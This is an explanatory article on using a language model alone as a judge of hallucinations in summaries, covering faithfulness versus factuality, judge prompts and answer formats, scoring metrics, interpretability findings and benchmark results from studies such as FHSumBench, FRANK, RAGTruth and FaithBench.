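# Using a language model alone to detect hallucinations in summaries

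## What the judge is given and what it is asked

Summaries written by large language models sometimes contain statements that the original document does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to look for them is to give a language model the document and the summary and ask whether the summary contains any. In the simplest version of this method, the model has no search engine, database or retrieved evidence, so it can base its verdict only on the two texts and what it learned in training.

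The question the model is asked matters a good deal. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article that mentions Belfast. One summary adds that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" and another that it is "a city in America", neither of which is stated in the article.

A summary is *faithful* if the document states or implies everything in it. A summary is *factual* if it is true, whether or not the document supports it. Both Belfast summaries are unfaithful, but only the American one is false. A summary can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

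| | True of the world | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the document** | No hallucination: the summary mentions Belfast and adds nothing | The summary correctly repeats a mistake in the article |
| **Not faithful to the document** | Factual hallucination: "a city of the United Kingdom" | Non-factual hallucination: "a city in America" |

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) allows a faithful summary to paraphrase, draw sound inferences and leave things out, though omissions may make it a poor summary. A single false addition, however, makes the whole summary non-factual. For example, one machine-written summary of a story about a London mayoral election counts as non-factual because it invented a Conservative MP, "Zac Goldwin", even though it also correctly added the year 2016.

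The two cells in the bottom row deserve different treatment, because people put true background into summaries on purpose. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. When checked only against the source, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews. Their score recovered when the researchers checked the same claims against outside knowledge, because the test of faithfulness alone had penalized true background as if it were invented.

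### The faithful but false summary

Qi and colleagues leave the top right cell of the table empty because they work with news articles and assume that the articles are correct. If everything in an article is true, then any statement in the summary that follows from the article is also true.

The assumption is convenient, but it can easily fail. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the example of a document that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding to show that an answer of 1998 can be correct but unfaithful. Conversely, a summary that repeats 2001 is faithful but wrong. Time can also make a faithful summary false. The article about the London election names Boris Johnson as the current mayor, which was true when the BBC published it. A summary that keeps the word "current" is false if read as a statement about today.

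In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) treat every evaluation as depending on a choice, often unstated, about what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In summarization, the document usually takes precedence. That rule is sensible for checking faithfulness, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know when Google was founded. Qi and colleagues list the missing combination among the limitations of their work.

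### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Much of the literature divides hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the source document, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something that can't be checked against it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) repeats this distinction. Both kinds are unfaithful, so both belong in the bottom row of the table, but either kind can be true or false and so fall in either column. If the article gives no hint of where Belfast is, both the true and the false additions about Belfast are extrinsic. Giving the correct date for Google when the document says 2001 is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the date is true.

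Papers differ on what "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination reworks material from the document into something the document does not support, whether or not it contradicts anything. One of their examples is "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", where the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he ever held it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later redefined "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data and used "intrinsic" for inconsistency with the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows that scheme and counts any response that the supplied text does not support as intrinsic. This makes "a city of the United Kingdom" an intrinsic hallucination, although it is extrinsic under the older definition.

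*Intrinsic knowledge* is what a model can state from its training rather than from the text it receives. It is also called parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The term is unrelated to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, and a model can use its intrinsic knowledge to recognize an extrinsic hallucination.

### The vanilla judge

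Qi and colleagues use the name *vanilla judge* for a language model that assesses a summary from the document and the summary alone. The model checks faithfulness against the document and factuality against its own intrinsic knowledge. It consults nothing else. They write this as

P(Y | X) = P(Y | C, Q)

where X is the whole input, C is the context, which includes the source document, Q is the query and Y is the model's output. The formula says little more than that the output depends on the context and the query. Its point is what is missing: there is no term for retrieved evidence. The output itself consists of two true-or-false answers, one on faithfulness and one on factuality, and the pair of answers picks out a cell of the table.

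A reader who doubts the verdict on faithfulness can check it against the article, but the input offers no way to check the verdict on truth unless the article happens to cover the point.

For the method to work, three assumptions have to hold:

1. The model can compare the texts. This takes more than matching words, since a good summary rephrases and condenses.
2. The model knows the relevant facts. It will certainly know where Belfast is. The job title of a local official in a ten-year-old news story is another matter.
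3. The model can keep the two questions apart. It must be able to say of one and the same phrase that it is true and that the article does not support it.

If any one of the three assumptions fails, the summary moves to a different cell. For the summary with "a city of the United Kingdom", a model that misses the addition, or treats it as faithful because it is true, will report no hallucination. A model that detects the addition but labels it false because the article lacks it will report a non-factual hallucination. Both errors can occur even when the model has the correct information about where Belfast is. The vanilla judge needs all three assumptions, whereas a plain check of faithfulness does not need the second and a quiz on general knowledge does not need the first.

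Even when the questions are kept apart, the judge may still need the document to decide whether a summary is true. For example, whether it is false to call Belfast "a city in America" depends on which Belfast the article is about, because there is also one in Maine. When Maynez and colleagues asked people whether summaries were true, they supplied the article so that the context would be clear.

### From human annotators to ChatGPT

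The separate treatment of the two properties in summarization largely begins with that study. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems of the time and one by the BBC journalist. Three annotators compared each summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. In a separate round, annotators judged whether the 1,869 machine summaries with such markings were true or false, this time with access to Wikipedia and Google Search.

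Every system hallucinated in more than 70% of its summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. About the same share of the journalists' sentences, 76.9%, contained material that the article did not support. The BBC prints these sentences as introductions to its articles, and they often carry true information that the rest of the text lacks. The researchers presumed the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them in the second round.

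In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined individual names, places, dates and numbers. In one example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary adds his first name, Jean-Claude, and his title, European Commission President. Both additions are correct and help a reader who has forgotten who Juncker is. The team labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, then a leading summarization model. The article supported 1,921 of them. Of the rest, 441 were factual hallucinations and 421 were non-factual. The remaining 55 misused material from the article, so the team set them aside as intrinsic hallucinations.

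About half of the additions were true, whereas the earlier study found fewer than one in ten. I would not put much weight on this difference.

One study counted whole summaries and the other counted single items, and the texts came from different systems. Cao and colleagues also labelled an item non-factual when they could find nothing about it online, so some of the 421 items may be true.

In March 2023 two groups used ChatGPT as the judge. In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) had it score summaries from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including consistency with the article. Their instruction mixed the question of whether a summary agrees with the article with the question of whether it is true. They defined consistency as agreement with the original article, but then told the model to consider whether the summary "does not make up untrue information".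 The Belfast summary is hard to score on those terms because its addition is true but not in the article.

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, cite that work and describe their own as the first systematic study of ChatGPT as a judge of consistency. They mostly asked for a yes or a no, and they defined consistency only as support by the article. Their judge therefore assessed only faithfulness, despite the word "factual" in the title. They note that they use "factual inconsistency" and "unfaithfulness" interchangeably, a habit that makes this literature confusing. Qi and colleagues later asked the same model about both faithfulness and factuality, and built a test set, FHSumBench, to test it.

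### How to score a judge

Suppose there are 100 summaries, of which 10 are unfaithful. A judge flags 12 summaries, and 6 of those 12 really are unfaithful.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, which is 6 out of 12, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge caught, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Many papers report their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which here is about 55%. All three figures depend on which class the judge is meant to detect, here the unfaithful summaries.

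Plain accuracy looks much better. The judge was right about 6 unfaithful summaries and 84 faithful ones, which makes 90%. But a judge that passed every summary without reading it would also score 90%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the share of bad summaries flagged and the share of good summaries passed:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (6/10 + 84/90) ≈ 76.7%

The judge that passes everything gets ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, which is chance. Luo and colleagues chose this measure because their six datasets were so unbalanced. The share of consistent summaries ranged from 6.6% to 90.6%, and the plain accuracy of a judge that always said "consistent" would have varied just as widely.

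With more than two classes, the same idea is called the *macro average*. It is the average of the scores for each class, so every class counts equally, however small it is. Suppose 4 of the 10 unfaithful summaries are factual hallucinations and 6 are non-factual, and the judge correctly labels 1 of the 4, 3 of the 6 and 84 of the 90 faithful summaries. The recalls are 25%, 50% and 93.3%, and their macro average is 56.1%. The pooled figure, 88 right out of 100, does not show how badly the judge did on the factual hallucinations.

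A macro average also depends on the number of classes. If the faithful but false cell counts as a fourth class, with no summaries in it and a recall of zero, the same judge's average drops from 56.1% to 42.1%. Something similar seems to have happened in Qi and colleagues' results. They report an overall recall of 46.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a vanilla judge on FHSumBench, which equals the sum of its three class accuracies divided by four. The same is true of their other vanilla judges except Qwen2.5-3B, a small model whose recall is the sum divided by three.

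## How the prompt becomes a verdict

A vanilla judge is an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. The prompt that Qi and colleagues used has these parts, in this order:

1. The task description tells the model to assess a summary for hallucination. It sets two questions: whether the summary contains anything that deviates from or misrepresents the document, and whether it includes factual inaccuracies.
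2. The answer format is JSON, a simple notation that other programs can read. It has two fields, "Faithfulness" and "Factuality", and each takes the value true or false.
3. Two definitions follow. Information is faithful if it is "directly inferred or logically entailed" from the document. It is factual if it agrees with "commonly accepted facts, general knowledge, or common sense".
4. A closing instruction rules out any explanation or extra text.
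5. The document and the summary come last, followed by the words "Your Judgement:".

For the summary that calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", the correct answer is:

`{"Faithfulness": false, "Factuality": true}`

The prompt's wording makes "true" ambiguous. The task description asks whether the summary contains errors, so "true" should mean that it does. But the definitions describe good properties, so there "true" means that it has no errors. Qi and colleagues intend the second meaning, as the worked examples in another version of their prompt show, but the vanilla judge gets no worked examples.

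In one of their cases, a summary added "home nation of the United Kingdom" after the word Scotland, and GPT-4o returned false for both fields. If the fields are read by their definitions, the model detected the addition but wrongly rejected a true fact. If they are read by the task description, it found no errors and so missed the addition. The answer is wrong either way, but the two values alone aren't enough to tell which mistake the model made. GPT-4o probably applied the intended meanings most of the time, since it labelled 95% of the non-factual hallucinations correctly. Under the reversed meaning, those same answers would have marked the summaries as clean.

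The format also has no value for "don't know". If a ten-year-old news story mentions a local official who wasn't in the judge's training data, the judge must still answer true or false.

### What the notation means

P(Y | C, Q) is the probability of the output Y, given the context C and the query Q. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output and prints one of them.

It makes that choice one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. If f is the answer on faithfulness and t the answer on truth, then

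P(f, t | C, Q) = P(f | C, Q) × P(t | C, Q, f)

Suppose the model gives "false" a probability of 0.8 in the faithfulness field and, having written that, gives "true" a probability of 0.6 in the factuality field. The probability of the correct answer for the Belfast summary is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The f in the last term means that the factuality answer is conditioned on the faithfulness answer, which the model has already written. The first answer can therefore influence the second, even though faithfulness and factuality are logically independent. The formula doesn't show how strong that influence is.

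### Other forms of answer

Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT two versions of a yes-or-no prompt, one of which asked for written reasoning first. When the model replied that a summary was "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent", they counted the summary as inconsistent. This follows from their strict definition, but it treats a summary with one wrong date the same as an invented story. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show where the error is or whether the inconsistent statement is true.

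Written reasoning can supply some of this, and it can also guide the verdict if it comes first. Luo and colleagues told ChatGPT to explain before answering, but they found that answers with the verdict first were not rare. In one case, the model declared a summary about an Italian electoral bill consistent and then gave its reasons, which could not have affected the verdict it had already written.

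A more detailed format gives every sentence its own label. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, tested judge prompts for a benchmark of long answers based on a supplied document. One prompt has the model mark each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, as with a greeting or an opinion. For supported and contradictory sentences, the model must also copy out the relevant passage of the document, which a person can check. The labels distinguish sentences that contradict the document from those that add to it, but not true additions from false ones, so both Belfast summaries would be marked unsupported. A long sentence with one wrong word also gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout. The benchmark keeps little of this detail, because it counts a whole response as inaccurate if a single sentence fails.

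In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a reason and then copy the hallucinated span exactly from the summary, or write "none". If a judge returned a span, the summary counted as hallucinated. This makes a verdict easy to check, and the team later showed the reasons and spans to people who were reconsidering disputed labels. But the team requested only the first hallucinated span, as short as possible. The output therefore doesn't show whether a summary has one error or five, and an editor who corrects the marked words can't assume that the rest is sound.

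Missing words are also a problem for this format. Luo and colleagues describe an article in which welfare recipients account for half of the income of a company called Radio Rentals. The summary dropped "half of", so it has no single wrong word to copy out. ChatGPT accepted this summary when asked a yes-or-no question, but when it had to choose between this summary and a correct one, it chose correctly and pointed out the missing proportion. A comparison can evidently expose an error that the model misses when asked a yes-or-no question, but it only ranks the two summaries, and the better one may still be unfaithful.

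A score, usually from 1 to 5, shows how serious a problem is but not what kind of problem it is. Luo and colleagues also tried a scale from 1 to 10, on which 10 meant that the document entailed every statement in the summary. One summary said only that the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy about Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. Three experts gave it full marks for consistency. ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10 because it left out the context of the dispute, although the definition did not require a summary to include that context. ChatGPT's explanation revealed the mistake, whereas the score alone would have suggested a serious hallucination.

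### From probabilities to a score

A judge that prints "4" may have been almost certain of it or may have nearly printed "3". The probabilities of the rating tokens contain this information, and a program can combine them into an expected rating:

expected rating = Σ r × P(r), for r = 1 to 5

Each rating is multiplied by its probability, and the results are added up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this calculation for G-Eval, a method of scoring text with a language model. The probabilities first need rescaling so that the five ratings add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. Here is an invented example in which the five ratings together have a probability of 0.80:

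| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the model | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Divided by 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Rating × probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 3.70 |

The expected rating is 3.70. A second summary, with rescaled probabilities of 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.50 and 0.40, has an expected rating of 4.28. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so a judge that printed only its most likely rating would treat the two summaries as equal. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the average with taking the most likely token, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

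Researchers who don't have access to the probabilities can estimate them by running the same prompt repeatedly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes running a judge 20 times at a temperature of 1, at which the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The estimate is rough, because a rating with a probability of 5% will be missing from about 36% of such sets of 20 runs.

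Averaging also hides disagreement among the possible ratings. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both produce an expected rating of 3.0, but only the split suggests that a person should check the summary. The expected rating is also not a probability of error, so a score of 3.70 doesn't show how many summaries with that score are unfaithful.

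To turn the score into a verdict, someone has to pick a threshold and flag every summary below it. Take 100 summaries again, 10 of them unfaithful, with invented results:

| Flag scores below | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 68.9% |
| 4.0 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 80.0% |
| 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 36 | 75.0% |

The summary with a score of 3.70 passes at the lowest threshold and fails at the other two, although the model is the same in every row. Accepting 36 false alarms to catch two more errors might make sense for a newspaper that checks every flagged summary by hand, but probably not for an automatic filter that deletes whatever it flags.

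An adjustable threshold can also make a method look more accurate than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) chose the thresholds that gave their scoring detectors the highest F1 on the test data, and they acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic. Their plain language-model judge returned only a label, so it had no threshold to tune.

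The wording of the prompt sets the threshold for a judge that answers yes or no. Jacovi and colleagues tested two similar versions of their sentence-labelling prompt, one of which told the model to be very strict. With the strict version, GPT-4o passed 32% of the inaccurate responses instead of 53%, but it flagged 17% of the accurate ones instead of 12%. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed in the same direction. The prompts also differed in a few other ways, so the instruction to be strict may not account for all of the change. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The second version of Jacovi and colleagues' benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), came with new judge models and a new test of the judge prompts.

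### Borderline cases and the definition

Strictness matters most for facts that many readers would supply without noticing. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, he became the youngest person yet to put on a green jacket in 1963, and he received his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would see this as a paraphrase, but others would see it as a new claim.

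Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a class of their own, called Out-Dependent. If D is the document, E is knowledge of the outside world and s is the sentence, then s belongs there when

D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s

A sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not entail it but the document and outside knowledge together do. Knowing what words mean doesn't count as outside knowledge. The researchers labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and found that about 9% on average were Out-Dependent. By comparison, about 6% of the sentences from GPT-5 were hallucinations. Because borderline cases are this common, a small change in the definition can alter a judge's results considerably.

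Existing instructions draw the line in different places. Applied to "a city of the United Kingdom", they give different answers:

| Source | Rule on outside knowledge | Verdict on the Belfast addition |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | The document must state or entail the information | Unfaithful |
| Jacovi and colleagues, strict prompt | None "unless it is truly trivial" | Depends on whether the judge finds it trivial |
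| Chen and colleagues, rules for human annotators | Allowed for general terms, but not for specific events, dates or people | Unclear, since a city is on neither list |
| Ding and colleagues | True statements that need it form a separate class | Out-Dependent |

In the example for the annotators' rule in the third row, a response calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, while the article mentions only his name. The correct label is "not mentioned", however well known the job title may be. But the prompt that Chen and colleagues gave their language-model judge lacks the rule's distinction between general concepts and specific people. It allows whatever the judge can directly infer from the source and rejects anything beyond "reasonable inference". A judge could follow that instruction sensibly and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the human labels.

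Longer instructions do not reliably help. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that asked for a general score, named a criterion or spelled out what each score meant. Across eight datasets, the detailed versions improved the correlation with human scores by at most 4%. The study tested 2024 models, and the result is an average over 34 criteria such as fluency and surprise, many of them unrelated to hallucination. Detailed instructions could still have a large effect on the few sentences that a definition does not settle.

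Because the vanilla judge has two fields, a strict version can mark the Belfast addition as unfaithful and still record that it is true. The user can then decide whether true background is welcome. If the judge gave only a yes or no, whoever writes the prompt would have to settle that question in the definition.

### What happens inside the model

The vanilla prompt rules out written reasoning, so the model has to compare the two texts internally before it prints its first answer. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced a similar process in Themis (about 8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (about 7 billion), two judges that other researchers had fine-tuned to rate text.

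Vasava and Jiang took summaries of news articles and had GPT-4o plant one error in each. Four types of error affected readability: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a spelling mistake and a change of order. The other four affected the content: a swapped name, a changed number or date, a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing, and an antonym or negation. Both judges then rated each clean summary and its corrupted version from 1 to 5.

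Each of these models passes its input through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At every layer, it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each token. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's activations separately. The rating comes from the activations of the prompt's final token after the last layer.

To find out which activations mattered, the researchers used a technique called activation patching:

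1. Run the judge on the clean summary and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted summary, which gets a different rating.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the rating moves back.

The measure is

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean summary has an expected rating of 4.2, the corrupted one 2.2 and the patched run 2.7, the patch recovers 0.5 of the 2.0-point gap, so the effect is 0.25. The effect is 0 if the patch doesn't change the rating and 1 if it fully restores the clean rating. For patches at the last token, the researchers replaced the expected rating with the difference between the model's raw scores for two ratings.

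In both judges, all eight types of error first register at the changed word, in the MLPs of layers 0 to 5. This is the least surprising result, because patching so early in the model is close to putting the original word back.

The middle layers are more informative. When a name or number was swapped, the effect of attention stayed concentrated on the changed word, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as the model looking up the matching detail in the article. When a preposition was wrong, the effect spread over the next two or three tokens, where the relevant grammar is. Patching only shows where the information matters, so the idea that the model is making a comparison there remains an interpretation.

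Information about the error reaches the last token mainly through attention in layers 13 to 15 of Themis and layers 14 to 17 of Prometheus, with further attention activity in Prometheus's higher layers. From there on, mainly the MLPs turn this information into a rating.

To see when the rating forms, the researchers applied the model's final output step to each layer's activations, a technique known as the logit lens. In Themis, the five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, and their probability rose steeply around layer 26. In Prometheus, the rise came at layer 25. The pattern appeared at the same layers on a second dataset with shorter, more heavily rephrased summaries. The lens may miss a rating that an earlier layer stores in another form, so the model may settle on a rating before the layers where it becomes readable.

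Themis's ratings depended on the type of error, with 2 for swapped names and antonyms, 4 for wrong tenses and 3 for the rest.

Most vanilla judges are general models with no special training in rating, so it matters whether the same process occurs without that training. Vasava and Jiang repeated the test on Llama-3-8B, the model Themis was made from. Information took a similar route to the last token, but the rating appeared two layers later, at layer 28, and the lower and upper layers were less specialised. This evidence comes from one small model, which changed its rating in only about 39% of the pairs.

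The task also differed from the vanilla judge's. For instance, the instructions for Prometheus combined accuracy with completeness. None of the planted errors was true background information missing from the article, so the study does not show how a model would handle "a city of the United Kingdom", where the right answers to the two questions differ.

Its results also cover only errors that noticeably changed the judges' ratings. The researchers dropped every pair in which the expected rating moved by less than 0.05, because the formula would then divide by a number close to zero. Only 25% to 40% of the readability errors and 50% to 70% of the content errors passed this filter. At least 30% of the planted content errors therefore barely changed the score, and the experiments do not show what happened to them inside the model.

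## Checking the summary against the document

A summary is faithful if the document *entails* every claim in the summary. A document entails a claim if anyone who accepts the document must also accept the claim.

Suppose a 2026 article reports that a town council voted 7–4 to shut the Elm Street library. Nine paragraphs later, it mentions that the library opened in 1961. The summary reads: "Councillors approved the closure of a library more than 60 years old to save money." A judge has to do four things:

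1. Find the relevant passages, which here are nine paragraphs apart.
2. Match the wording. "Approved the closure" means the same as "voted to shut", although the two phrases have no word in common.
3. Draw the inferences that the text licenses. A library that opened in 1961 is more than 60 years old in 2026.
4. Combine the results. The article gives no reason for the closure, so "to save money" is unsupported, and that one claim makes the whole summary unfaithful.

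The third step needs a rule that separates inferences from guesses. One judge prompt in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) allows information that is explicit in the source or "clearly and unambiguously inferred" from it, but not outside knowledge or speculation. The library's age meets this standard, but the motive doesn't, even though saving money is a common reason for closing libraries.

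Rejecting a claim takes more reading than accepting one. The judge can accept the claim about the vote once it finds a sentence that supports it, but it has to check the whole article for support before rejecting the claim about money.

### What the document contributes

A model might spot some unfaithful summaries without seeing the document, because some errors sound implausible and others contradict its intrinsic knowledge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how well this works by giving three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) the same items with and without the source.

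The main test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Some of the claims come from summaries and others from long answers to questions or similar texts. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, not far above chance, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

Using a better model can't make up for leaving out the document. Without it, the three judges were within 2.2 points of each other, even though Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

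The document helped on all 11 datasets, and much of the benefit came from preventing false alarms. The share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. False alarms also fell on 632 sentences from FRANK, a set of news summaries with human labels. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged slightly fewer of the sentences with errors, about 84%, but only 31% of the correct ones, so a flag was much better evidence of an error.

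RAGTruth is another collection of text that language models wrote from supplied material. People marked the words that the material didn't support. The three judges had to quote each error and were scored on how many characters of their quotations overlapped with the human markings. This test is demanding, and all the scores were low. Claude Opus 4.8 reached an F1 of 21.7% without the source. With the source, the weakest judge reached 33.6% and the strongest 47.6%.

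One RAGTruth item shows why the source matters. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in any of three runs. The judge flagged the reply once it could read that passage.

All three researchers work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the experiments and tested 81, of which only 32 met the thresholds they had set. Most of the quantitative predictions they had derived from their theory failed. The gap between judging with and without the source was among the predictions that held. The LLM-AggreFact figures are the most reliable in the paper because they compare the judge's verdicts directly with human labels.

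### Less text, more text and the wrong text

A judge may not need the whole document. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Its recall of errors was 90.8%, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the researchers' own threshold for success. When they instead removed only those sentences from the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

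This pattern makes sense because an invented claim has no support anywhere in the source, so cutting the source does little to hide it. But a sound claim looks invented once its evidence is missing. High recall on a shortened source is therefore easier to achieve than it sounds, and false alarms are the better measure of how much the judge loses when the source is cut.

The recall figures are also less reliable than the LLM-AggreFact results, because a small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. In a larger RAGTruth run, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it, according to this matcher. A stricter matcher, which looked only for overlapping quotations, gave 95% and 92%, because a judge that quotes nearly everything will also quote the errors.

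A language model working alone has to read everything, because picking out the closest sentences, as this shortcut requires, takes a separate retrieval step. But mixing the true source with 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents lowered recall by only 2 to 5 points.

Giving the judge the wrong document was much worse. The judge raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with another item's source of similar length. These counts are high partly because the researchers pooled the complaints from three runs. Still, accidentally attaching the wrong article would produce a longer list of complaints than attaching nothing.

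Many test sets also include a reference summary, a good summary of the same article by a person, and it might seem helpful to show it to the judge. On FRANK it backfired:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| Article | 76.9% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

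Kumar and colleagues think that the judge compared the summary with the reference summary instead of the article because that was easier. Two summaries are similar in length and form, whereas checking a sentence against an article requires finding the right passage first. But an article can have many good summaries, and a correct detail in one may be missing from another. If the summary gives the library's age and the reference doesn't, a judge that relies on the reference will flag that detail even though it is correct. The result was the same in three runs, all with the same judge and dataset. Giving the judge a reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

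### GPT-4o and its contemporaries

Kumar and colleagues varied what the judge could see. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, always supplied the document and varied the model and the instructions. They tested six language models zero-shot on four sets of summaries:

- AggreFact's summaries come from systems that predate ChatGPT, such as BART.
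- The RAGTruth summaries come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral.
- TofuEval covers summaries of meetings.
- FaithBench covers short articles, with summaries by ten more recent models.

Two of the prompts asked about the whole summary. One was the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4o in Jacovi and colleagues' tests, and the other was Luo and colleagues' prompt, which asks for reasoning before a yes or a no. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the four larger models, in percent:

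| Model | Prompt | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jacovi | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | Luo | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high | Jacovi | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini-high | Luo | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Jacovi | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Luo | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 |
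| Qwen-2.5-72B | Jacovi | 71.6 | 74.0 | 68.8 | 55.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Luo | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 | 75.3 |

No judge reached an average of 78%. The choice of prompt sometimes mattered more than the choice of model. On TofuEval, Qwen-2.5-72B was the worst judge in the table with one prompt (68.8%) and the best with the other (83.4%). All four models did better on TofuEval with Luo's prompt, but three of the four did better on FaithBench with Jacovi's. A score for "GPT-4o as a judge" is therefore specific to the prompt and dataset used.

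The averages also depend heavily on FaithBench. Without it, GPT-4o with Luo's prompt would average 82.4% instead of 77.4%.

### Why FaithBench is so hard

FaithBench is hard by design. It uses the 75 articles from a public hallucination leaderboard whose summaries caused the most disagreement among several detectors. When detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong, so every detector used in the selection is likely to do badly on the benchmark. GPT-4o with Luo's prompt was one of them, which may partly explain its 62.5%. The other judges in the table weren't used in the selection, and they scored between 55.2% and 68.8%. These scores measure performance on contested cases, and a judge would probably do better on everyday summaries.

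Annotators read ten summaries of each article and sorted the hallucinations into three kinds. *Unwanted* ones contradict the article or lack support. *Benign* ones are absent from the article, but general knowledge supports them. *Questionable* ones are unclear. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen:

| Label | Summaries | Used in the test |
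|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | Yes, as unfaithful |
| Consistent | 203 | Yes, as faithful |
| Benign | 84 | No |
| Questionable | 67 | No |

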